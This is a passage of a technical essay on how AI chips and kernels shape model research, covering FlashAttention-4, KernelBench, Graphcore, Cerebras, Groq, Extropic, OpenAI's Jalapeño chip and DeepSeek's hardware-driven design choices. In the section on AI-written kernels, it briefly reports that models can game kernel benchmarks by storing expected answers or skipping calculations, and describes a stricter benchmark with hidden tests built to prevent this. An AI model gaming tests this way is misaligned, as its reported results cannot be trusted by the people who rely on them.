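These two options cover many published variants, and over a thousand code repositories use FlexAttention, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*. But researchers often find a promising variant and then need a specialist to rewrite it for speed. At its launch, FlexAttention ran at roughly 80% of the speed of FlashAttention-3 on Hopper chips. Its relative speed later fell to about 60%, even though both had improved.

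The gap grew much wider on Blackwell. A fast attention kernel there has to coordinate data movement, matrix multiplication and exponentials precisely, and FlexAttention's Triton version couldn't express the necessary techniques. PyTorch's developers solved this by inserting users' changes directly into FlashAttention-4, which made FlexAttention 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the Triton version on workloads limited by arithmetic.

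The faster version is also less flexible. On Blackwell, the smallest block of scores it can skip is 256 by 128, twice the size of the Triton version's, so attention patterns with smaller gaps save less time. It also can't train parameters inside a user's score function, so researchers who need that have to use the slower version.

FlexAttention therefore helps most with methods that keep the structure of attention. It can't express capsule routing or Mamba's state update. Researchers can still write kernels for those methods in Triton, but they won't have FlashAttention's specialists to rewrite them for the next chip.

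### Kernels written by AI

AI models could do some of the missing specialists' work. Many researchers test this ability with KernelBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to replace PyTorch code with a faster kernel that gives the same results. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares reported results on KernelBench's second level. A system called STARK solved every task on an A100, and its kernels ran 2.69 times as fast as PyTorch's eager mode on average. Another system, QiMeng-Kernel, averaged 1.22 times PyTorch's speed. Its kernels beat PyTorch on 66% of the tasks but doubled its speed on only 8%.

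These averages can be misleading because, without safeguards, a model can score well by storing the expected answers or skipping part of the calculation. They also depend on the baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a stricter version that adds hidden tests and lets PyTorch use TF32. This format speeds up 32-bit work by running it on the tensor cores at slightly lower precision. Under these rules, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88, and no model beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% also used more peak memory than PyTorch. The test dates from July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

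A faster kernel may also do little to speed up a complete model. *Kernel Forge* (2026) reports speedups of up to 2.83 times on selected operations, but the largest gains were often on operations that took little of the total running time. If an operation takes 5% of a model's running time, making it 2.83 times as fast speeds up the whole model by about 3%. The operations that take the most time usually have excellent kernels already.

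These tests are pessimistic for unusual methods, though, because they compare AI-written kernels with ones that specialists have refined for years, and a new operation has no such kernel. Barham and Isard's alternatives were a compiler that could be eight times too slow and a workaround that moved a hundred times too much data. A kernel at 88% of the speed of a well-tuned one would be a large improvement on either.

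Mainstream researchers can use the same AI models to write kernels, but they have less to gain. FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71% of the B200's peak on attention, so even a perfect kernel could make it only 1.4 times as fast. An operation running at 3.6% of peak has far more room for improvement. AI-written kernels should therefore narrow the gap between popular and unusual methods, if the models can write good kernels for operations that rarely appear in their training data.

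It is still uncertain whether AI agents can get unusual methods running well on existing chips, because KernelBench builds its tasks from standard PyTorch operations. Lukyanenko's port is encouraging because his agents fixed problems that required much more than copying a known solution. But his network was a transformer, and he already had working PyTorch and JAX versions to check the results against.

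### What better kernels can't fix

Even an ideal kernel can't exceed the roofline. On an H100, a method that can't use the tensor cores is limited to about a fifteenth of the chip's peak speed for matrix multiplication. If a poor kernel reaches only an eighth of that limit, the method runs at about 1/120 of the peak. Better software could make it eight times as fast, but it would still run at about a fifteenth of the peak.

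How much faster an unusual method can be made to run therefore depends on why it is slow. The extra data movement in the capsule case was a software problem that a good kernel could have mostly removed. Randomly scattered zeros are a hardware problem, so researchers who invent a network with them have to rearrange the zeros or look for a different chip.

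## Can chips built for other ways of computing survive?

A researcher whose method doesn't suit a GPU needs a company willing to build a different chip. Hooker wrote in 2020 that developing a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years.

The most advanced chips now cost far more to develop. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that developing a fairly large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million (Tom's Hardware, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). About $314 million of that pays for software and $154 million for verification, which means checking the design before manufacturing. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported an estimated design cost of $500 million for OpenAI's first chip.

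This work ends with tape-out, when the company sends the finished design to the factory. This step alone costs tens of millions of dollars and typically takes about six months, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*. If the chip doesn't work, the company has to correct the design and pay for another tape-out.

Startups often spend much less than the $725 million estimate. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* points out that this figure assumes a company with no earlier designs to reuse. SemiAnalysis worked with several startups that built chips on a 7-nanometre process for $50 million to $75 million each, including software. Those costs are within Hooker's range, so an unusual chip may still be affordable on an older process, but it then has to compete with GPUs from newer factories.

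A chip built for another way of computing also has to compete on price. A development cost of $60 million adds $60,000 to the price of each chip if the company sells a thousand, but only $60 if it sells a million. Companies with unusual chips therefore need many customers quickly, but most customers already have programs they want to run.

### Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras

Several startups chose dataflow designs, which spread a calculation across the chip and pass data from one part to the next. These designs keep most of the data in small, fast memories beside the arithmetic circuits, so the chip uses a large, slower memory less often.

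The British company Graphcore divided its chip into more than a thousand cores, each with its own memory and able to run its own program. This design suits branching and irregular data that GPUs handle badly, such as the links between atoms in a molecule. Graphcore never came close to Nvidia's sales, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank bought it in 2024.

Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips. It designed the cores to skip individual zeros, so the chip could in principle exploit randomly scattered sparsity, which tensor cores cannot. Groq built a chip with no large memory. Its compiler plans every movement of data in advance, which makes the timing completely predictable.

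*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight accelerators on language model inference. It tests chips from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, another dataflow company, against chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Intel. The table combines the paper's figures with each chip's break-even point from the roofline model. The last column gives the time per token for Llama 3.1 8B with a small batch.

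| Chip | Memory for the model (GB) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Break-even point (operations per byte) | Time per token (H100 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 | 100 |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 64 | 2 | 319 | 49 |
| Groq | 0.23 | 80 | 2.4 | 30 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 | 21,000 | 6 | 23 |

The Groq and Cerebras chips have low break-even points, so they would suit methods that reuse each number only a few times. On either chip, memory bandwidth wouldn't limit a recurrent network with an arithmetic intensity of about 8, although the network would still have to compute its steps in order.

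Yet the startups' customers mostly want transformers. All three companies serve Llama models online, and Golden and colleagues used Groq's and SambaNova's services in the speed test. Generating text with a transformer requires little arithmetic per byte of data moved, so the startups found a mainstream task that suits their unusual hardware.

Cerebras has more than 6,000 times the H100's memory bandwidth but generates tokens only 4.4 times as fast, presumably because other delays limit the speed once memory is no longer the bottleneck.

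Groq's chips have a different problem, which is their small memory. It takes about 70 of them to hold the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision. Golden and colleagues calculate that a model with 70 billion parameters requires between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on the type of accelerator. By their calculations, Groq would offer one of the best combinations of speed and energy use for generating text at this larger size only if communication between the chips took no time.

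By the same calculations, Cerebras does best with small batches, while the H100, AMD's MI300, Google's TPU and SambaNova are better at the larger batches companies use to serve many people. Cerebras also draws 80% of its maximum power when idle, compared with 20% for the Nvidia and AMD chips, so it has to be busy about a third of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

The comparison has some weak points. Its newest Nvidia chip, the H100, is two generations behind the latest. Golden and colleagues also report that moving a byte across a Cerebras wafer takes tens of thousands of times less energy than moving one between H100s. But their printed formula divides power by time when it should multiply them, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

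The researchers' experience with the software may matter more to someone inventing new methods. PyTorch has over 3,000 operators, while Groq and SambaNova each support only a few hundred. Groq's hardware lacks PyTorch's standard attention operation, and preparing a model for the hardware can take 75 minutes. The researchers worked with Groq for about a year and a half to get a Llama model running on nine racks of its chips. Even then, they could run only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand, and they couldn't try variants. Although the hardware would suit an unusual method in theory, it was harder to use for one than a GPU.

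Groq and Cerebras have found large partners through inference. In December 2025, Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia, which also hired Groq's founder. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. Both deals were meant to make language models respond to requests faster.

### Chips that compute with spikes

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which send brief pulses called spikes. An artificial spiking neuron keeps a running total, v, which it updates at every time step:

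vₜ = λvₜ₋₁ + the weights of the inputs that have just spiked

The factor λ is slightly below one, so the total v decays when no input arrives. If v passes a threshold, the neuron sends its own spike and resets. It does almost no computation between spikes.

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs and 2% of them spike at each step. A neuromorphic chip performs 20 additions per step, where an ordinary network would need 1,000 multiplications and additions. But one spike carries very little information. If the network needs 100 steps to reach an answer, the total rises to 2,000 additions, and most of the saving disappears. These chips are therefore most promising for signals that are quiet most of the time, such as those from a camera that reports only changes.

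Intel introduced its Loihi research chip in 2017. Loihi can adjust its own connections using local rules, for example by strengthening a connection when the input neuron fires just before the output neuron. SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester designed mainly for brain research, uses a million simple processors to simulate networks of spiking neurons in real time.

Local rules have not trained anything comparable to a large language model, and backpropagation doesn't work directly on spikes because it needs outputs that vary smoothly. A small change in a parameter usually doesn't push a neuron over its threshold, so the output stays the same. Researchers often get round this by replacing the threshold with a smooth curve when they calculate the adjustments. Training is the stage that needs the most computation, and they usually do it on GPUs, which are poorly suited to spiking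 networks because they process all the missing spikes as zeros.

Loihi and SpiNNaker have survived as research machines, used mostly by people who study neuromorphic computing. Like the neural chips of the 1990s, they lack a widely used application that would pay for rapid successors. But an established company or a university can keep such a project going for years without that application, while a startup cannot.

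### Extropic's turn to transformers

Extropic builds chips from probabilistic bits, or pbits. A pbit is a small circuit that uses the electrical noise in its transistors to switch randomly between −1 and +1. Neighbouring pbits influence the probability of each value. The company's Z1 chip has about 270,000 pbits and uses less than one watt, according to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026). Each pbit connects to 16 others.

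This chip naturally suits energy-based models, which assign an energy to every pattern of pbits and make low-energy patterns more likely. Z1 directly produces the randomness these models use, while a GPU has to simulate it with arithmetic. The models descend from the Boltzmann machine, a neural network that Hinton and two colleagues described in 1985. Extropic's earlier research concentrated on energy-based models and on relatives of the diffusion models that generate images.

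In September 2026, the company turned to transformers because of what it called a "very pressing need" to make running them more energy-efficient. The resulting models, Z1T, rely on a property of the pbit. If its neighbours have the values h₁ to h₁₆, its average output is

tanh(b + J₁h₁ + … + J₁₆h₁₆)

where b and the J's are adjustable and tanh is a smooth curve that runs from −1 to +1. This is a weighted sum followed by a curve, the same calculation as a unit in an ordinary neural network. The chip gets the answer by sampling the pbit many times and averaging. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many.

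Extropic had to change the transformer considerably to fit it on the chip:

- **Numbers.** Four pbits represent one number, so 16 connections leave room for only four inputs per unit. In a layer with 512 inputs, more than 99% of the parameters have to be zero.
- **Attention.** Z1T doesn't compare every pair of tokens. It keeps running totals over the earlier tokens, weighted by their keys, and adjusts the weights of the nearest few.
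- **Normalisation.** A transformer regularly rescales its rows of numbers. Z1T replaces this with another tanh, which the pbits can calculate.
- **Everything else.** A second chip handles the operations that don't fit, such as exponentials and division. This is an FPGA, a digital chip whose circuits users can reconfigure.

To test how much this sparsity hurts performance, Extropic trained versions of GPT-2 in which each unit had 4, 16, 32, 64 or 128 inputs, and compared them with a fully dense version. Every version improved with more computation, but the results suggested that the dense one performed better for the same number of operations. Extropic argues that Z1 can still use less energy overall because each sparse operation takes so little. However, the experiments were small. The largest used 10¹⁸ operations, which one B200 running at its peak could finish in under eight minutes.

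### What Extropic estimated and what it measured

Extropic advertises Z1T as over 100 times as energy-efficient as a GPU. That figure is based on the company's estimates of the energy Z1 will use, not on measurements of a Z1 chip. Extropic made those estimates from experiments with similar pbits in an earlier prototype.

| Result for a four-layer model | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token, Z1 and FPGA, without the final step | 0.29 microjoules | Estimate |
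| Energy per token, Z1 and FPGA, with the final step | about 136 microjoules | Estimate |
| Energy per token, H100, without the final step | 4.1 to 40.9 microjoules | Calculated from assumed utilisation |
| Speed, Z1 and FPGA | about 17,000 tokens per second | Estimate |
| Speed, H100 with a compiler | about 9,800 tokens per second | Measured |

The advantage is 139-fold if the H100 runs at 10% utilisation, 28-fold at 50% and 14-fold at 100%. Extropic assumes the H100 uses 0.177 picojoules per operation, which favours the GPU because a 700-watt chip could achieve that only at about 4,000 trillion operations per second, four times the H100's speed for dense 16-bit matrices.

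The final step, in which a language model scores every token in its vocabulary to choose the next one, makes a much bigger difference. This step is a dense matrix multiplication that Z1 can't do. Running it on the FPGA would take more than 400 times as much energy as the rest of the model. Extropic leaves this step out of its comparison for both systems and suggests that a GPU or another accelerator could do it. But if the step used 136 microjoules in both systems, the 139-fold advantage would shrink to 1.3-fold.

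In a large model, the final step is a much smaller part of the work, so this problem would matter less, but others may grow. The estimate leaves out the energy needed to move data between Z1 and the FPGA. It also assumes there are enough Z1 chips to hold the whole model, but doesn't calculate how many that would take. The test model corresponds to a dense one with 11.55 million parameters, about 1/700 the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

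The speed comparison uses one text at a time, which puts the GPU at a disadvantage. The H100 reached only 0.006% utilisation because the model was so small, and Extropic acknowledges that batching would make the GPU substantially more efficient.

Extropic's measurements support the more modest but useful conclusion that transformer-like models can still learn with very few connections, though with some loss of quality per operation. The company also estimates that, even excluding the final step, Z1 itself would use only 3% of the energy and the FPGA would use the rest. Extropic says a chip designed for such models could be up to 1,000 times as efficient as a GPU, and it is using the results to plan future chips.

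Extropic designed Z1 before it considered transformers, but demand for transformers is now influencing the chip's successors. Transformers are also being adapted to the hardware, and Z1T is already quite different from a standard transformer. For now, Extropic's customers are experimenters. The company has shipped dozens of desktop systems containing its first prototype chip, and plans to give early users access to Z1 in 2027.

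### Making the usual chips more general

In Computer Architecture Today, the Google DeepMind engineers Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg propose making successful accelerators more general and programmable as a cheaper way to support unusual methods. They prefer this to the two common strategies of funding many different machines or concentrating on making the successful ones cheaper and easier to get.

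They cite the GPU as a precedent, because Nvidia had made it programmable enough for scientific work before neural network researchers took it up. They also cite YouTube's video chip, whose designers hardwired only the calculations that take a lot of computing and rarely change. They consider an accelerator too specialised if it can't adapt to new approaches.

Finding someone to pay for the flexibility is difficult. If general-purpose circuits take enough space to slow matrix multiplication by 5%, a company that spends $1 billion a year on transformers loses about $50 million worth of computing a year. The benefit goes mainly to researchers whose methods may not exist yet. Nvidia's early customers paid for programmability more willingly because games also used it. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg call their own route the hardest, since nobody uses hardware features until they are supported, and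 unused features don't get support.

SambaNova's chip shows that flexible circuits aren't enough. Its units can be rearranged to suit different calculations, and Hooker listed this type of chip among the possible ways to avoid being locked into one use. In tests by Golden and colleagues, it beat Nvidia's A100 by 12% on large attention operations, but the A100 was up to seven times as fast on simple functions such as the sine. SambaNova's software has only a few hundred operators, so customers can't use much of the chip's flexibility.

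It is technically possible to build a chip that supports more than one kind of computation. In an article on Human Progress, a Stanford group describes a chip it built that handles both sparse and conventional calculations efficiently. On average, the chip used one-seventieth of the energy of a CPU, though a GPU would have been a harder comparison, at least for dense work.

### Public funding

Companies have little reason to pay for hardware that may take decades to become useful. Hardware based on new materials, for example, can take 10 to 20 years to develop. Hooker therefore argued for sustained public as well as private funding. She cited a $1.5 billion programme from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and a $47 billion Chinese semiconductor fund, but doubted that even this would be enough.

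A public budget of $1.5 billion would pay for only two chips at an estimated $725 million each, but 20 to 30 at the costs SemiAnalysis found among startups. A government that wants variety would do better to fund many chips on older manufacturing processes, if it can accept that none of them will match the latest GPU on ordinary work.

In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) call for a coordinated programme to make AI 1,000 times as efficient within ten years. The 30 authors, who come from universities and companies including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, complain that "tomorrow's chips are optimized for today's workloads." They propose national initiatives, shared facilities and more support for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing.

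They also argue that industry's concentration on large language models can limit the search for new directions, and that universities are better placed to explore them. Many of them would benefit from the funding they recommend, but the division of labour makes sense because a university can study a chip for years without needing many customers for it.

Giving researchers access to existing chips is a cheaper form of support than building new ones. Golden and colleagues had help from the national research resource and from a government laboratory that keeps a collection of AI accelerators. Without such facilities, few independent researchers could find out how an unusual chip performs or what its software can't do.

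### OpenAI's Jalapeño

AI may also make chips cheaper to design. The most prominent test is OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with expertise from the chip company Broadcom, and that the chip is for inference, not training.

OpenAI used its own models to explore versions of the design, speed up verification and improve the arithmetic circuits. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the team went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, reports the claim that OpenAI halved the usual time. This is consistent with the 18 to 24 months that Tom's Hardware gives as typical.

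The size of the saving depends on where the count begins. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out, which is still fast but only 11% to 33% below the typical range. AI also doesn't explain all of the saving. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, and OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers.

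Design work on the chip began in mid-2024, according to Shan and colleagues, and OpenAI planned to start using it by the end of 2026. That is about two and a half years, within the range Hooker gave in 2020. Faster design doesn't shorten the manufacturing that follows tape-out or remove the need to test the chip afterwards.

In OpenAI's tests on three large open models, the finished Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at peak throughput, and completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI calculated the work per watt from each chip's rated power. A new team's first chip is usually uncompetitive, so the result suggests that a large company with a clear target can now enter the market quickly.

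AI also helped with the software. OpenAI used its coding agent to get three models, which it had not originally planned for, running fast on Jalapeño within two months. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts.

This could greatly reduce the cost of entry. Software and verification account for $468 million of the $725 million estimate for an advanced chip. If AI halved both, the total would fall by about a third, to $491 million. A startup with an unusual chip might gain even more, because it can't borrow kernels from anyone. Golden and colleagues see AI-written kernels as a way to overcome the poor software that held back several accelerators they tested.

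### More kinds of chip, or more chips for the same models?

Cheaper design reduces the number of chips a company must sell to break even, which makes some chips for smaller markets worthwhile. If a company earns $5,000 on each chip, it has to sell 100,000 chips to recover development costs of $500 million, but only 50,000 to recover $250 million. A chip for a method with no users would still have no buyers, so the first new chips are likely to serve narrower parts of the work that people already do.

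Jalapeño fits that expectation. OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, told Lorica (2026) in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* that the project began because OpenAI wanted to lower the cost of inference. The three models in the published tests are all mixture-of-experts transformers. OpenAI says the architecture can support changing designs, and the two-month ports partly confirm this, but it chose the chip's memory, network and circuits by studying language models.

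Sankaralingam (2026), a researcher at Nvidia, argues in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* that AI could widen the search for chip designs. He estimates that a design team seriously considers only 50 to 100 structurally different chips per generation. He thinks automated systems could examine thousands every week and cut this stage of design from many months to a few weeks.

He cites the two stages of inference as an example of what human designers miss. Reading a prompt needs a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer needs a lot of memory bandwidth. Chips specialised for each stage could deliver 1.8 to 2.5 times the throughput of uniform ones, yet for years every major company made a single design for both.

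He also tested whether language models can invent hardware. He took the problem from each of 95 recent research papers and left out the solution. An AI system then proposed five solutions to each problem. Another model judged 471 of the 475 proposals viable, including 232 that matched the published mechanism. The success rate is less certain because the judge was an AI, and a viable idea is still far from a working chip. But the experiment suggests that a shortage of ideas won't limit the variety of chips.

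But his proposal could strengthen the existing feedback loop. The automated system would use measurements from chips in commercial use to determine which problems to solve. If mixtures of experts grew from 20% to 45% of the work, the system would start designing for them. A method that nobody runs would produce no measurements, so nothing would lead the system to design for it. Sankaralingam says automated design has become practical partly because the industry has converged on transformers, which provides a stable target.

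Faster design would still help new methods in one respect. If a company could develop a chip in one year instead of three, it would not have to predict so far ahead what customers will run. A method that suddenly became popular would then get suitable hardware sooner, although it would first have to become popular on chips designed for something else.

Extropic's users face this problem. Until Z1 is available, most of them will develop programs for it on a simulator that runs on GPUs.

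## Do laboratories with different chips build different models?

Some of the largest AI laboratories use different chips from one another. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Chinese laboratories mostly have to choose between weakened Nvidia chips and Chinese ones, because the United States restricts exports of the best GPUs. If chips influence the direction of research, these laboratories should build different models.

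The export controls are close to a natural experiment because they changed which chips some laboratories could buy, for reasons unrelated to neural network design. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes detailed accounts of how it builds its models.

### How the H800 shaped DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with the export rules. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, which connects the GPUs inside one machine, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. According to figures in *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026), the H800 kept the H100's 16-bit matrix speed and memory bandwidth.

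The slower links mattered because V3 is a mixture of experts. Each expert layer has 256 experts and sends every token to eight of them, plus a shared expert that receives every token. Zhao and colleagues describe an arrangement that spreads the experts over 64 GPUs in eight machines. A GPU can send 200 gigabytes per second to others in its machine, but only 50 over InfiniBand, the network between machines.

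If a token's eight experts are in eight different machines, its data has to cross InfiniBand eight times. If several of the experts share a machine, one copy can cross InfiniBand and NVLink can pass it on to each of them. DeepSeek therefore made the router choose experts from at most four machines. A router that picked eight experts at random would reach about 5.3 machines on average, so the limit cuts traffic over InfiniBand, the slower link, by roughly a quarter or more. The drawback is that a token can't always go to the experts that suit it best.

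V3 also stores unusually little data for each token. In ordinary attention, every layer keeps separate keys and values for several heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run side by side. V3 learns in training how to compress the keys and values of all its heads into one short row of numbers. Each of its 61 layers stores 576 two-byte numbers per token, or about 70 KB per token in total, compared with 516 KB for Llama-3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would need 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama.

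DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which Zhao and colleagues say no openly released large model had done before. To limit rounding errors, it used a separate scale factor for each 128-by-128 block of parameters and for every 128 values passing between layers. In trials on two smaller models, accuracy fell by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. But the H800's tensor cores couldn't apply the scale factors, so the program had to keep moving partial results to the ordinary cores.

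DeepSeek invented a number format called LogFMT but didn't use it because GPUs convert to and from it too slowly, a small but clear case of the hardware lottery. LogFMT stores numbers as logarithms to shrink the data that GPUs send one another. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version gave better accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats. But GPUs calculate logarithms and exponentials slowly, and the conversion could add 50% to 100% to the communication overhead.

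Only the routing limit follows directly from the export rules. Compressed attention and 8-bit training would save just as much on an H100, and DeepSeek had already used compressed attention in V2. Scarcity may still have encouraged both, because a laboratory that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to get more out of each one. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues say "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the company to just over 2,000.

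### How much a faster network would help

Zhao and colleagues estimate how fast V3 could generate text if communication between experts were the only limit:

1. Each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time and exchanges each one with nine experts. A token is a row of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. That makes 3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes, or about 6 million.
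2. At 50 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes 121 microseconds.
3. The system alternates between two batches, with one communicating while the other computes, so each layer takes two such periods, or 242 microseconds.
4. With 61 layers, each new token takes 14.76 milliseconds, which is about 67 tokens per second.

The paper repeats the calculation for the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack that connects 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second. The links are 18 times as fast, so the time per token falls to 0.82 milliseconds, or about 1,200 tokens per second.

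Both figures are theoretical, and the gap would be smaller in practice. The estimate assumes that computation never takes longer than communication, but in long conversations attention usually takes most of the time.

In such a rack, a limit on the number of machines would serve little purpose, so a laboratory with NVL72s could omit it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the next major version, says that DeepSeek eventually removed the limit too, and redesigned how it divides work between chips to keep training efficient. It also wrote a kernel that splits the experts into small groups, so that the chips can send tokens for one group while computing another. On Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, this kernel ran general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. Better software had removed the need for the limit, which was the most direct effect of the export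 rules on V3's design.

### What DeepSeek asked chip makers for

Zhao and colleagues also list changes they want in future hardware. By the time they published, newer products already offered some of them.

| Request | Product that Zhao and colleagues cite |
|---|---|
| Tensor cores that apply scale factors to small blocks | Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs |
| Network cards that use several separate networks at once | Nvidia's ConnectX-8, which supports four |
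| One system for links within and between machines | Huawei's Unified Bus |

This paper cites Blackwell as an example of block scaling, so Nvidia can't have added the feature in response to it. DeepSeek may have asked earlier, but other customers were also moving to low precision, which gave Nvidia enough reason to add it anyway. The remaining requests include circuits that compress data as it travels and more precise addition in 8-bit calculations. DeepSeek also wanted a separate processor to handle communication, which occupied up to 20 of each H800's processing units during training.

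The V4 report recommends something different. It calculates when a faster network stops helping a mixture of experts. If a token is a row of *h* numbers and an expert's inner layer has *d*, the expert multiplies the token by three tables of *h* × *d* numbers, which takes 6*hd* operations. Sending the token there and back takes 3*h* bytes. That is 2*d* operations per byte sent, or 6,144 for the largest V4 model.

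A B200 can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it would need links of about 730 gigabytes per second for communication to keep up with computation. An NVL72 rack provides more than that. An H800 would need about 320 gigabytes per second but has only 200 within a machine and 50 between machines. Real programs run below peak speed, so they need somewhat less. Once links are fast enough to keep up, DeepSeek advises chip makers to use the space on the chip for something other than more bandwidth.

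The V4 report also proposes changing the model to suit the chip, by replacing a function inside each expert that needs exponentials and division. DeepSeek kept the function in its next model, V4.1 Flash.

### Chips that favour different kinds of attention

Later export rules also restricted a chip's arithmetic speed, which changed what made a good design. Nvidia's H20-3e, a chip made for China, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second but has 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Its break-even point is 31 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H800.

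V3's compressed attention suits the H800 much better than the H20-3e. All 128 heads reuse the same short row of stored numbers, so when generating text it does about 242 operations for each byte it reads, according to Meng and Pan's calculations. The arithmetic and the reading take similar time on an H800, but on an H20-3e the arithmetic takes nearly eight times as long as the reading.

Meng and Pan developed a version of this attention that can run in two ways with the same parameters. One uses V3's compact storage, and the other stores more data and does only about 16 operations per byte. They converted DeepSeek's V3.1 model to this version without further training. The second way was 22% to 35% faster on eight H20-3e chips at equal batch sizes, but the compact way was faster on a single H800. The conversion barely changed the model's average score on eight standard tests, but made it noticeably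 worse at predicting ordinary text.

StepFun, another Chinese company, designed its Step-3 model for cheaper chips from the start. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) argues that V3 does too much arithmetic to save memory. Step-3's attention reads about as many bytes as V3's but does less than a quarter of the operations. Its ratio is 128 operations per byte, just below the break-even points of Nvidia's A800 (156) and Huawei's Ascend 910B (175).

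On Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, Step-3 generated 4,039 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 2,324 for V3. So a design meant for weaker chips also did well on stronger ones, though part of the gain came from how StepFun divided the work between GPUs.

These cases show chips influencing design, but the influence leaves a lot of freedom. StepFun's figures for several models, with about 8,000 tokens of text already stored, give the following ratios:

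| Model | Developer | Attention operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 510 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 256 |
| Step-3 | StepFun | 128 |
| Qwen3 MoE | Alibaba | 32 |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Huawei | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 8 |
| MiniMax M1 | MiniMax | 4 |

V3's figure is about twice Meng and Pan's because StepFun assumes that each stored number takes one byte instead of two. All the developers except Meta are Chinese and worked under the same export controls, yet the figures for their designs differ by a factor of more than 100. Llama, from an American company that could buy any chip, falls within that range. Huawei's own model is also far from the break-even point of the Ascend 910B. If chip access determined the design of attention, the Chinese models should resemble one another more closely.

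### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

Huawei trained a large mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips at 30% utilisation, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). It had first chosen the model's dimensions by simulating how they would run on the hardware. DeepSeek reported 39% to 44% utilisation for V3 on H800s, but it measured this against the chips' 16-bit peak, which overstates utilisation for a model that did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits.

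Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that Huawei and DeepSeek need each other because DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power and Huawei has no other leading laboratory to demonstrate its chips. At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its main kernel libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

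So far, the move has mostly involved inference. When V4 came out in April 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that the most advanced Chinese models were still trained on US chips. But several Chinese chip makers could run V4 on the day it was released. For earlier models, only Nvidia had done this, according to TrendForce. V4 also ran on AMD's GPUs (LMSYS, 2026), so it was not tied to one company's chips.

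DeepSeek gave up some accuracy for this portability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that the company uses a standard 4-bit format called MXFP4 in the part of attention that picks which earlier tokens to read. Other formats were more accurate in its tests, but it wanted to support as many hardware platforms as possible. For the stored keys and values, it could use a more accurate 4-bit format, similar to one of Nvidia's, because the program unpacks the numbers before multiplying them, so the chip doesn't need circuits for that format.

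DeepSeek also designed V4 partly with future chips in mind. The model stores most of its experts' parameters in 4 bits and multiplies them by 8-bit values. The 4-bit format saves memory, but on existing chips the multiplication runs no faster than it would with two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's developers calculate that future hardware could do it a third more efficiently.

TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips were serving a substantial share of V4.1 Flash's users by December 2026. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. The model typically began its answer within 277 milliseconds and then produced 138 tokens per second for each user.

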